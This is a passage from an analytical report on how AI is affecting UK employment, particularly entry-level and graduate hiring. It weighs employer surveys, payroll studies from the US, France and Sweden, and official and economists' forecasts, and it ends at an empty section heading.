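Weak demand has become a less convincing explanation. The economy grew by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in over two years (Young, 2026, *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter*). If demand were the main problem, vacancies should eventually recover, though this might take several months because employers often wait to see whether growth will last. The ONS named AI and cloud companies among the sources of growth, and these can expand their output a great deal without hiring many people.

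Pay growth does not suggest that employers are competing hard for workers. It slowed to 3.5%, according to *Wage growth slows to 3.5 per cent as unemployment falls again* (Young, 2026). Traders were betting that the Bank of England would raise interest rates in December, which would discourage hiring again and make AI's effect even harder to isolate.

### Losses that the evidence would miss

Employer surveys easily miss posts that a company never advertises. Suppose a firm of 100 people would have hired five more but uses AI to handle the extra work instead. If the ONS asks whether AI has changed its headcount, the manager will probably say no, because the firm still employs 100 people.

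Data on job adverts can reveal those missing posts, but adverts can also fall when employment has not. If 15 of the firm's 100 employees normally leave each year, it advertises 15 posts to replace them. If only ten leave because the job market is weak, it advertises ten posts, a third fewer, and still employs 100 people.

Surveys of AI users also miss damage at businesses that don't use AI. A translation agency may cut staff after losing half its clients to a chatbot, but the ONS attributes cuts to AI only at businesses that use the technology themselves. If the agency closes, it will not answer any survey. A company that stops commissioning freelance illustrators can truthfully report no change in headcount, since the freelancers were never on its payroll.

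Studies that compare firms can overstate job losses when people move between those firms. Suppose two firms have 100 staff each, and two people leave the firm more exposed to AI for the less exposed one. The firms now have 98 and 102 staff, a gap of about 4%, which is close to Klein Teeselink's estimate, although all 200 people still have jobs. Comparisons of occupations can mislead in the same way when, for example, an administrator becomes a care worker.

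Delay affects all of these sources to different degrees. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* explains that firms usually stop advertising posts and reduce hours before they make anyone redundant, because redundancies are costly. Falling adverts in occupations exposed to AI could therefore be an early sign of lower employment, or only a slowdown in recruitment that employers later reverse. Klein Teeselink's data end in 2025, when few British organisations were ready to use AI agents, so they could not capture much of the effect agents might have on jobs.

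## What is happening to entry-level jobs?

Young people in Britain are finding it harder to get a first job. In office work, AI is probably part of the reason. But entry-level hiring has fallen by about as much as hiring in general, so the wider slump in recruitment probably matters more for most young people. Between 2024 and 2026, executives became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

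### A reversal among executives

In Accenture's 2024 UK survey, 40% of executives expected AI to increase demand for entry-level roles, such as trainee and graduate posts, while 22% expected a decrease. By early 2026, 15% expected an increase and 37% expected a decrease. The 25-point fall in the share expecting an increase is the largest change among the answers about jobs that Accenture has published for both years. If the samples were random, the margin of error for that fall would be about five points.

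In 2026, 48% of executives predicted neither a rise nor a fall in demand for entry-level workers, up from 38% in 2024. They presumably expected no change or didn't know. Many of the optimists therefore seem to have become neutral or unsure rather than pessimistic. Accenture warns that AI could sharply reduce the number of people starting in entry-level jobs if employers act on expectations of lower demand, but 63% of the executives it surveyed did not predict a fall.

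Accenture found that 49% of UK executives expect AI to reduce national employment, while 37% expect it to reduce demand for entry-level roles. So at least 12% expect national employment to fall but don't expect lower demand for entry-level roles. They may think AI will cut jobs among mid-career clerical staff or middle managers. Accenture gives no time frame for the entry-level question, so some of them may instead expect entry-level demand to fall later.

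### Accenture's more hopeful survey

Accenture got nearly the opposite result shortly afterwards when it asked a different group of leaders about entry-level hiring. In its *Pulse of Change* (2026), 52% expected to hire more entry-level staff because of AI, and 73% said their organisation would probably create new entry-level roles focused on AI within two years.

| | UK survey | Pulse of Change |
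|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | February–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
| Respondents | 395 executives in Great Britain | 3,000 top executives in 20 countries |
| Organisations | Medium-sized and large | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Subject | Demand for entry-level roles | Entry-level hiring |
| Horizon | Not given | Not given |
| Expect an increase because of AI | 15% | 52% |

Company size is unlikely to explain the difference. In the CIPD and Bank of England surveys, larger firms expected deeper cuts from AI, so executives at very large companies should be more pessimistic than those in Accenture's UK survey.

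Region doesn't easily explain it either, since the share among European leaders was also 52%, according to Outsourcing Today's *Accenture Study*. British leaders could still be much gloomier than other Europeans. The survey had 3,000 respondents in 20 countries, an average of only 150 per country, and Accenture has not published a separate British result.

A better explanation is that the global survey asked leaders about their own organisations, while the UK question seems to have been about demand in general. A leader who plans to hire more juniors but expects rivals to hire fewer would count as an optimist in the global survey and a pessimist in the UK one.

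The wording could also matter a lot, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them. If Accenture asked its global leaders whether they agreed that AI would lead them to hire more juniors, it would get more positive answers than if it offered a choice of more, fewer or about the same. Accenture has not published either question in full.

The top executives in the global survey may also be more enthusiastic about AI, as 82% of them were increasing their investment in it. They decide how many people their companies hire, which is a reason to take their answers seriously. But a company that plans to create new AI roles may still hire fewer juniors if it drops more entry-level posts than it adds.

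### How many employers have already cut?

In a survey of British employers, 36% said they had reduced the number of entry-level jobs for 16- to 24-year-olds in the previous 12 months, according to Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*. The polling company Survation surveyed 1,001 senior business leaders for the Work Foundation, a research organisation at the university. Euronext reported that the fieldwork ran from 7 to 20 May 2026.

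| Employer size | Reduced entry-level jobs | Invested in AI or automation that reduced entry-level roles |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 staff) | 24% | 24% |
| Medium-sized | 48% | 58% |
| Large (250 or more) | 46% | 60% |
| All | 36% | 43% |

The 60% is a share of all large employers, including those that did not cut entry-level jobs. It does not mean that six in ten of the employers that cut those jobs blame AI.

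These results are hard to reconcile. 46% of large employers said they had reduced entry-level jobs, so at least 14% said that AI or automation had reduced these roles at their organisation but did not say they had reduced entry-level jobs. Some of them may have replaced the lost roles. For example, a retailer that automates ten trainee bookkeeping jobs and hires ten more warehouse trainees could truthfully answer this way.

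Other respondents may have misread the statement, which combines two claims. A manager who has just bought an AI system may agree after reading "invested in AI or automation" without thinking hard about whether the system reduced entry-level roles. The statement also covers older technology, such as self-service tills.

In another survey, published by King's College London, only 22% of employers, and 29% of large ones, had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. That question was not limited to entry-level roles, so the share should have been higher if the Work Foundation's 43% were mostly about AI. The Work Foundation itself says in *First steps* that AI has had only a limited impact on employment to date and does not alone explain the weakness in hiring.

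The 36% is more useful than the 43% because managers can answer the question without judging what caused the cuts. But it counts employers rather than jobs, and the Work Foundation's articles don't give the share of employers that added entry-level jobs, so the poll doesn't show how far these jobs fell overall. The low figure for small firms is only partly reassuring, because a business with six staff may have had no entry-level job to cut.

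### Why AI might replace juniors first

Employers often give beginners routine work, such as summarising documents, entering data or writing simple code. These tasks suit AI because they have clear instructions and a manager can check the result. Senior employees already correct trainees' drafts, so they can correct a chatbot's without changing much about how they work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford University, suggest a related explanation based on two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from textbooks, such as the rules of accounting. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing when a client's figures look wrong. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. AI systems learn from written material, so they may replace codified knowledge while making tacit knowledge more valuable.

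Junior jobs are also easier to cut, because a company can hire fewer graduates without dismissing anyone or paying redundancy, and it can reverse the decision a year later if the AI performs worse than expected.

But AI can also make juniors better value for money. Suppose a senior analyst costs £80,000 a year and a junior who does half as much work costs £35,000. Getting a senior's worth of work from juniors then costs £70,000, though supervision may use up the £10,000 saving. If AI raises a junior's output to three-quarters of the senior's, the same work costs about £47,000. The company then has a good reason to hire more juniors, as long as it has enough work for them and someone to check what they do.

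Recent graduates may also be quicker to learn AI tools. Beck Bailey, Accenture's global chief diversity officer, told a conference that the company has committed to hiring more entry-level staff in 2026 than in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Accenture Employs 786,000 People*, the company is betting that people who grew up using ChatGPT will bring useful AI skills. Accenture sells AI services, so it has an interest in presenting itself as proof that AI and young workers go well together. But hiring costs it money, so the commitment is more persuasive than a survey answer.

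Companies also need juniors because they will need experienced staff later. Fortune (2026) reported in another article that IBM plans to triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026 and rewrite its job descriptions for AI, but that it appears to be an outlier. A company that pays to train beginners can lose them to a rival once they know the job.

### What payroll and hiring records show

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age in each group from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026.

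Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 2% between 2022 and June 2026, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young Americans lost their jobs. Of every 1,000 workers in this age group in 2022, about 570 were in the exposed occupations and 430 in the others. By June 2026, the numbers were about 507 and 473, a total of 980. Employment rose for every older group over the same period.

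The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers who already had these jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found the same pattern in the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. At companies that had advertised for staff to introduce generative AI, junior employment then fell sharply compared with other companies, mostly because hiring slowed, while senior employment hardly changed.

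Several results suggest that AI is a cause of the gap in the payroll data. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, and it hardly changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Using data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, they also found that youth employment fell in the occupations where people most often handed whole tasks to the AI, but not in the same way where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

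But there are three serious reasons for doubt, all of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss:

- **Education.** Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the difference in youth employment growth is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to nine. This may be because AI replaces the knowledge that graduates learn at university, or because graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted education during the pandemic.
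- **Earlier trends.** The most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their position relative to the least exposed has worsened by about 30 points since mid-2020, of which 13 only undid the boom. The other 17 took it below its level before the pandemic.
- **National data.** From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample but only two in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

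The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The national comparison gives the strongest reason of the three to doubt that the 19% applies to a whole country, but it stops in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has widened since.

### Fewer hires, but also fewer departures

French records show a similar pattern among young workers, but there is little sign so far of a fall in total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the French central bank, compared hiring in occupations with different exposure to AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since November 2022, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations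 and 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap was smaller for older workers.

The study combines official records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a central bank survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, employers were making about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the occupations most exposed to AI. If those 75,000 hires make up the whole 28.3% fall, about 20,000 would have been lost even if hiring had fallen only as much as in the least exposed occupations. On this comparison, AI could account for at most the remaining 55,000.

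The number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. An exposed occupation that once hired and lost 100 young people a year would now hire 72 and lose 77. It would shrink by only five people a year, but there would be 28 fewer openings for first-time job seekers. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found a large fall in hiring but no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

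It also makes the cause harder to identify. Employers may be hiring less because they have fewer leavers to replace. Or people may be staying put because there are fewer jobs to move to, in which case AI could have started the process by reducing openings. Both probably happen at once.

A Swedish study found a smaller effect. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones. The researchers used records of the country's whole workforce from 2019 to June 2025 and compared people working for the same employer, which rules out the explanation that exposed workers tend to work at struggling firms. They attributed the overall decline in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, not to AI.

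The Canadian evidence is less conclusive. The Institut du Québec (2026), a research institute, noted that young IT workers had lost jobs since ChatGPT's release and that recent graduates faced an especially difficult job market, but said it was impossible to establish that AI was the cause.

Canada has had other shocks, too. In its January 2026 article *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, Statistics Canada pointed to the pandemic, population growth from immigration and trade tensions with the United States.

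### Britain's shortage of first jobs

More than a million people aged 16 to 24 in the UK were not in education, employment or training (NEET) in the first quarter of 2026, the most since 2013. The share was 13% in the next ONS figures, published in late August, according to The Spectator's *Is AI really taking young people's jobs?* (2026). The NEET rate differs from youth unemployment, which The Star described in April as the highest in a decade. Students looking for part-time jobs count as unemployed but not as NEET, while young people too ill to look for work count as NEET but not as unemployed.

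Graduate jobs have become especially scarce. The job site Adzuna counted 8,383 graduate vacancies in June 2026, down 46% in a year and 84% from their peak in 2017. Those percentages imply about 52,000 vacancies at the peak and 15,500 in June 2025, so more than four-fifths of the fall happened before mid-2025, when most employers did not yet have much experience with AI agents. Adverts understate hiring by firms that recruit through universities, and employers may have stopped using the word "graduate" for some jobs.

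The Work Foundation found that the average number of weekly vacancies open to people with no work experience fell by 49% between 2016–17 and 2025–26. By late 2025 there was one such vacancy for every three young people who were not in education, employment or training.

Entry-level hiring has not clearly fallen faster than other hiring. LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), which the government published in June, reports that UK hiring in April was 14% lower than a year earlier and that entry-level hiring fell by a broadly similar amount. If AI were the main reason young people can't find work, and it mostly replaced juniors, entry-level hiring should have fallen much more than other hiring.

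AI looks more important when LinkedIn's figures are broken down by occupation. Entry-level hiring fell by 29% for accountants, 28% for graphic designers and 27% for software engineers, while it grew in sales and customer-facing roles. AI has become good at most of the work in the three occupations where hiring fell. LinkedIn and the government unit still say more research is needed before drawing conclusions, and technology companies have had other reasons to hire fewer engineers. LinkedIn's data also come from its own users, who are more likely to be accountants than bar staff.

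### Would cheaper young workers help?

Young workers have become much more expensive to employ. The government raised the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds by 26% between April 2024 and April 2026, from £8.60 to £10.85 an hour. The rate for people aged 21 and over rose by 11% over the same period, to £12.71.

If the minimum wage were the main cause, the damage should be greatest among people under 21 and in low-paid industries such as hospitality and retail. It probably is an important cause there, especially since the other suspect, the increase in employers' National Insurance, is a poor explanation for people under 21. Employers don't pay that tax on most workers in this age group. But the minimum wage can't explain much of the fall in hiring of trainee accountants or software engineers, who usually earn more than the minimum. It also can't explain why gaps opened between occupations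 more and less exposed to AI in the United States, France and Sweden.

The minimum wage is starting to affect some graduate jobs. At £12.71 an hour, a 37.5-hour week pays about £24,800 a year, which is close to the starting salary in lower-paid professions. An employer who used to offer £23,000 for those hours now has to pay more or leave the job unfilled.

Higher wages and AI can also together eliminate a job that neither would have eliminated alone. A 19-year-old office assistant working 35 hours a week on the minimum wage earned about £15,700 a year in 2024 and earns £19,700 now. If AI could do the same work for £18,000, it would have been more expensive than the assistant in 2024 but would be cheaper today. The British Chambers of Commerce has similarly warned that AI and rising employment costs may together lead businesses to question whether they need many entry-level roles, according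 to TBC's *BCC warns of growing threat to entry-level jobs* (2026).

The government is trying to create jobs with subsidies. Its Jobs Guarantee will fund six months of work, at 25 hours a week, for people aged 18 to 24 who have been on the benefit Universal Credit and looking for work for 18 months. It should support about 90,000 people over three years, or an average of 15,000 at a time. That is small compared with the million young people who are not in education, employment or training, and some employers may use the subsidy for jobs they would have created anyway.

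Some large recruiters expect the market to improve without much help. Marco Amitrano, who runs the accounting and consulting firm PwC in the UK, expects professional services firms to hire more young people again. In *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026), he blames economic instability and low investment for weak recruitment over the past year or two, and rejects the claim that AI will reduce the number of young people PwC hires.

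Amitrano knows the industry well, and his explanation fits the general fall in hiring. But PwC competes for graduates and would not gain from telling them that AI may take their work. Its own recruitment has not yet recovered, either. PwC hired about 1,300 young people in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025, and has not decided how many to hire next year.

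## What do economists and official bodies forecast?

Official forecasters expect more people to be working in Britain in 2030 than in 2026, but their forecasts end years before the executives' ten-year horizon. Economists in a large American survey expect the share of adults who work or want to work to fall slightly by 2030, by about as much as an ageing population alone would cause. They expect a bigger fall if AI progresses rapidly, but they consider such rapid progress fairly unlikely.

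### Official forecasts of rising employment

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the economic forecasts behind the UK government's budgets. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the OBR forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. It expects unemployment to peak just above 5% in 2027, then fall to 4.3% by 2030 and eventually to 4.1%.

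The OBR also expects the adult population to grow by about 320,000 a year, while the share of adults in the labour force falls only slightly. Together, these imply that employment will rise from about 34.3 million in 2026 to 35.2 million in 2030 (2.6%). Output grows by about 6% over the same four years, well above the growth in output per worker.

The OBR estimates how much the economy could produce, given how many people are available for work and how productive they are. It then expects output to recover to that level by 2031 and unemployment to return to its equilibrium rate, roughly the rate at which inflation is stable. In this kind of forecast, higher productivity raises output but does not change the number of jobs. The forecast seems to contradict the 49% of executives, but it is not based on an estimate of how many jobs AI will remove and create.

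The forecast is therefore weak evidence that executives who expect net job losses are wrong. If AI leaves many people with skills that no employer wants, the equilibrium unemployment rate could rise above 4.1%. The OBR says it is still considering how to reflect the evidence on AI in its employment forecasts.

The Bank of England's July forecast, which the OBR reproduces, is slightly more pessimistic, with unemployment at 5.3% in 2027 and 5.2% in 2028, the last year shown. According to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'* (2025), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, expects AI to displace workers much as the Industrial Revolution did, but not to cause mass unemployment.

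In March the OBR modelled a scenario in which unemployment peaks at around 7%. About 700,000 more people would be out of work than if unemployment were 5%, and government borrowing would be £20 billion a year higher on average. The October outlook does not link this scenario to AI. It treats AI mainly as a possible source of faster productivity growth. An extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year could reduce borrowing by around £50 billion by 2030–31. On these figures, an AI boom could help the public finances even if it raised unemployment. But the OBR modelled higher unemployment and faster productivity growth separately, and the Treasury would gain less if the benefits went to profits, because Britain taxes wages more heavily than profits.

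### How many jobs could higher productivity remove?

If AI raised output per worker by 0.2% a year for ten years and total output did not grow in response, Britain would need about 2% fewer workers, or about 700,000 of its 34 million.

Other productivity estimates are much higher. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites a range of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. British executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected a gain of 1.86% over three years, or about 0.6 points a year.

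| Estimate | Added productivity growth per year | Jobs lost after ten years if output does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| OBR | 0.2 points | 0.7 million |
| OECD, low | 0.4 points | 1.3 million |
| British executives | 0.6 points | 2.0 million |
| OECD, high | 1.2 points | 3.8 million |

The last column shows worst cases rather than forecasts. Output will almost certainly rise in response, and the British executives expected extra output to save about a quarter of the jobs. Still, the table shows that enormous net job losses from AI by 2036 are consistent with the top of the OECD's range but not with the OBR's productivity figure.

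### Accenture's three scenarios

In 2024 Accenture modelled how much generative AI could add to annual UK output by 2038, two years beyond the horizon of the 49%.

| Scenario | Speed of adoption | Displaced workers | Unemployment | Gain in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rapid | Lack the skills for new jobs | May rise | £251 billion (7.8%) |
| Cautious | Over 15 years | Adapt, but some take worse jobs | Little or no rise | £561 billion (17.4%) |
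| People-centric | Not given | Move smoothly into good jobs | No rise | £736 billion (22.8%) |

The model reallocates working hours saved by AI to tasks that are harder to automate. It predicts which jobs people can move into by comparing the skills that occupations need. For example, a bookkeeper might find it fairly easy to become a payroll adviser, but not a plumber.

Most of the gap between the scenarios comes from what displaced people do next. If AI allows 80 people to do the work of 100 and the other 20 all find equally productive jobs, output rises by 20%. If only eight do, output rises by 8% and 12 people are unemployed. The technology is equally good in both cases, and output rises in both, which is how the aggressive scenario can add £251 billion a year while people lose their jobs.

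Accenture assumed that unemployment wouldn't rise in the people-centric scenario. The scenario therefore shows how much a smooth transition would be worth, but not that one is likely or that redesigning jobs around people would bring it about. Accenture also varied the speed of adoption and the ease of finding work together, so the scenarios don't show how much each contributes. Rapid adoption with good retraining might produce more than any of the three scenarios.

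Accenture concluded in 2024, based on its survey of business leaders, that Britain was closest to the aggressive scenario, in which unemployment might rise, even though only a third of executives then expected AI to reduce national employment. It did not say how far unemployment would rise, so the scenario can't be turned into a forecast of net job losses.

All three of Accenture's scenarios are optimistic about output. The OBR's estimate of 0.2 percentage points a year would add about 3% to output over 15 years, less than half the gain in Accenture's worst case.

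### Jobs that AI could do

Some of the largest figures in the British debate measure how many jobs AI could automate, not how many are expected to be lost. City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* reports a government estimate that current AI could automate 10% to 30% of jobs, or roughly 3 to 10 million. The estimate gives no timeframe and doesn't count new jobs.

The UK government's January assessment cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60% in the United States. The IMF divides these workers by "complementarity", which depends on factors such as how serious a mistake would be and whether society would accept AI working unsupervised. About 35% of UK workers are in exposed jobs with high complementarity, where AI is more likely to help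 them. Another 32%, or about 11 million people, are in exposed jobs with low complementarity, where AI is more likely to take over their tasks.

The government warns that researchers have not tested such exposure measures extensively against what happens to real jobs. It gives no estimate of its own for job losses, and says the evidence doesn't yet answer many of the most important policy questions. Diana Johnson, the employment minister, told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, PoliticsHome reported. She added that the government was planning for a range of outcomes.

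### What economists expect

The most detailed recent survey of economists covers the United States. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours.

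The researchers asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in 2025. The median economist expected it to fall by 1.6 percentage points over five years, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. Karger and colleagues describe the declines each group expected by 2030 as small and consistent with demographic change, so these forecasts aren't evidence that AI will cause large net job losses by then.

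The economists also made separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work, and it outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. HCAMag, a magazine for personnel managers, published the participation forecasts for each scenario.

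| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of US participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects US labour force participation to fall to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. About half of the fall by 2050 would be due to AI, which Karger and colleagues equate to around 10 million American jobs. The same AI-related fall in Britain would be a little over 2 million people at today's population.

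The economists are very unsure about participation in this scenario. They gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The typical range for 2030 was 54.7% to 62.3%, so participation might fall sharply or hardly change. For 2050 the range was 45.5% to 61%.

They also expected faster economic growth in the rapid scenario, at 3.3% a year up to 2030 instead of 2.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, gives their unemployment forecast in that scenario as 6%, below the level after the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the fall in employment would come from people leaving the labour force.

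These results may not represent economists in general. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. They paid experts $100 an hour and weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but experts willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may still differ from those who did not respond.

In an earlier, less precise poll, the Clark Center asked leading American economists in 2025 whether AI would substantially increase growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most respondents agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

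Some people in the AI industry expect far worse. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The AI experts in the survey were much closer to the economists than to Amodei, at least in their central forecasts.

### Why the forecasts differ

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run comes mostly from different views of how AI will affect the economy, rather than how capable it will become. They could separate the two because everyone had made forecasts for the same three levels of AI progress. The participation forecasts show how uncertain the economic effects are. The median for 2050 is about four points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, while the typical economist's range within the rapid scenario spans more than 15 points.

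The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures without estimating how likely each is. In two of them, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI is equally capable and can automate most of what a remote worker does, but the results are opposite.

In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks because of the law, public attitudes and a shortage of computing power. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of drastically cutting staff. Unemployment is stable, and workers in jobs exposed to AI spend their higher wages in restaurants and on building work, which creates jobs in those industries.

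In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many roles that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. Unemployment reaches "recession-era levels". Consumers spend less and much of the profit goes abroad, which cancels out almost all the expected economic growth.

The Government Office for Science doesn't give a figure for recession-era unemployment, but the rate peaked at about 8.5% after the financial crisis. A rise from 5% to 8.5% would mean about 1.3 million more unemployed people. If half of displaced workers found new jobs, AI would have to displace around 2.5 million people to cause that increase.

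AI's effects may be slow. Some economists in the American survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Others expected shortages of power, chips and data centres to hold AI back. However, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) argues that AI is likely to arrive faster than earlier technologies, because people now adopt new technology more quickly and AI is improving rapidly. Speed matters for employment because retirement can absorb much more of a loss of a million jobs over 20 years than over three.

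**New work** is harder to forecast than lost work because researchers can list the tasks people do now but not the ones that don't exist yet. The government's January assessment lists the rate of job creation and how quickly workers change roles as gaps in the evidence.

Policy could change the result. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any response by the UK government, so its worst scenarios show what might happen if ministers did nothing. In the American survey, economists thought a retraining programme would raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030 if AI progress was rapid, undoing more than a quarter of the expected fall. About 72% supported such a programme, but they gave it only a 10% chance of happening. They expected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to lower participation by two percentage points, presumably because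 some people would choose not to work.

### Assumptions that AI has overtaken

AI has improved faster than several of these forecasts allowed for. In June, the Government Office for Science reported figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In March 2024, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person 4 minutes about half the time. By February 2026, they could do the same with tasks that take 12 hours, which means task length had doubled roughly every three months. At the seven-month doubling that Accenture and the UK government's January assessment reported, task length would have reached only about 40 minutes.

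The slow scenario in the American survey already looks too slow for software. In it, AI can complete half of day-long freelance jobs by 2030, and METR's figures suggest that models were close to this by the time the survey ended. AI had not met all of the scenario's conditions, which also include household robots and count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, and they would probably give it less now. If they moved that probability to the faster scenarios without changing anything else, their forecasts for participation would fall.

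Accenture's 2024 scenarios are also dated. They covered only language tasks and mostly assumed chatbots that help people work, not agents that do the work themselves. More capable AI would raise the potential gain in output but also displace more people, making it harder to defend the assumption that they all find good jobs.

Low productivity estimates from that time have a similar problem. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity, partly because AI could not do many of the exposed tasks reliably. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so for agents that can finish a day's programming.

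Forecasts of slow adoption could still be right even if AI improves. The OBR notes that only 30% of businesses used AI in September 2026, though that was twice the share two years earlier. It also looked for AI's effect on output per worker between late 2024 and mid-2026. Growth reached 7.6% a year in information and communication, up from 5.6% before the pandemic, as you would expect in an AI boom. But growth also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI can do little of the work, and slowed from 2.5% to 0.3% in finance, where it can do a lot.

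## Can executives' expectations bring about the losses they predict?

Executives who expect AI to reduce employment can cause some of the losses, because employers base hiring and training partly on what they think AI will soon do. Junior staff are the most at risk. But there is little evidence so far that these beliefs have lowered total employment in Britain, and employers who turn out to be wrong have good reasons to change their plans.

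### From belief to job loss

Accenture briefly argues that executives' expectations can contribute to job losses, in the same passage as the 49% figure. Leaders who assume displacement is inevitable have less incentive to help their workers move into other jobs. Those workers then find it harder to move when AI takes over their tasks, and more of them end up out of work.

The first step makes financial sense, because the value of retraining depends on how long the new job will last. Suppose an insurer could spend £6,000 teaching a claims handler to investigate fraud, which would make her work worth an extra £3,000 a year. If the insurer expects the fraud job to last five years, the training returns £15,000, well above its cost. If it expects AI to take over fraud work within a year, the training returns only £3,000, so it decides not to train her. When AI takes over routine claims, she loses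 her job and can't move into fraud work, even though that work may still exist.

This example depends on what the insurer expects to happen to its own jobs. An executive who expects the losses to happen at other firms still has a reason to train people. But if she expects rivals to lay off thousands of experienced people, she may plan to hire them and save the cost of training her own.

Some evidence suggests that employers act on their view of the wider economy. *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* reports that firms with higher forecasts for national output increased their employment and investment more over the following year. Firms' own prospects probably explain some of this link, since a firm with a full order book may also feel optimistic about the national economy.

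### A hiring freeze based on belief

Forrester, a research and advisory company, argues in *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine* that hiring managers who believe AI replaces junior staff will stop hiring them, whether or not the technology can do the work, and so cause the losses they predicted. Forrester considers forecasts of large-scale displacement wrong or at least "dangerously premature", and traces much of the fatalism to AI companies.

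Forrester's article doesn't independently confirm Accenture's argument. The article followed a three-day event that Accenture hosted for industry analysts in Bangalore, and it praises Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, for hiring more juniors. It gives no data on how many managers have stopped hiring for this reason.

Most employers would quickly notice if they were wrong about AI, but a mistaken belief can last much longer in junior hiring. A restaurant that stops hiring waiters because it expects robots will discover its mistake on the first busy Saturday. Many trainees produce little at first, so a company that skips a year's intake may not miss them for months, and it will be several years before it misses the experienced staff they would have become.

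Employers would be less tempted to freeze hiring if they could train juniors faster. Forrester reports that Accenture has cut the time juniors take to become productive from six months to two weeks. On a salary of £30,000, that would reduce the cost of a junior before they become productive from £15,000 to about £1,150. Few employers are likely to manage such a large reduction, especially in professions where trainees have to pass exams.

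### From fewer trainees to a shortage of experienced staff

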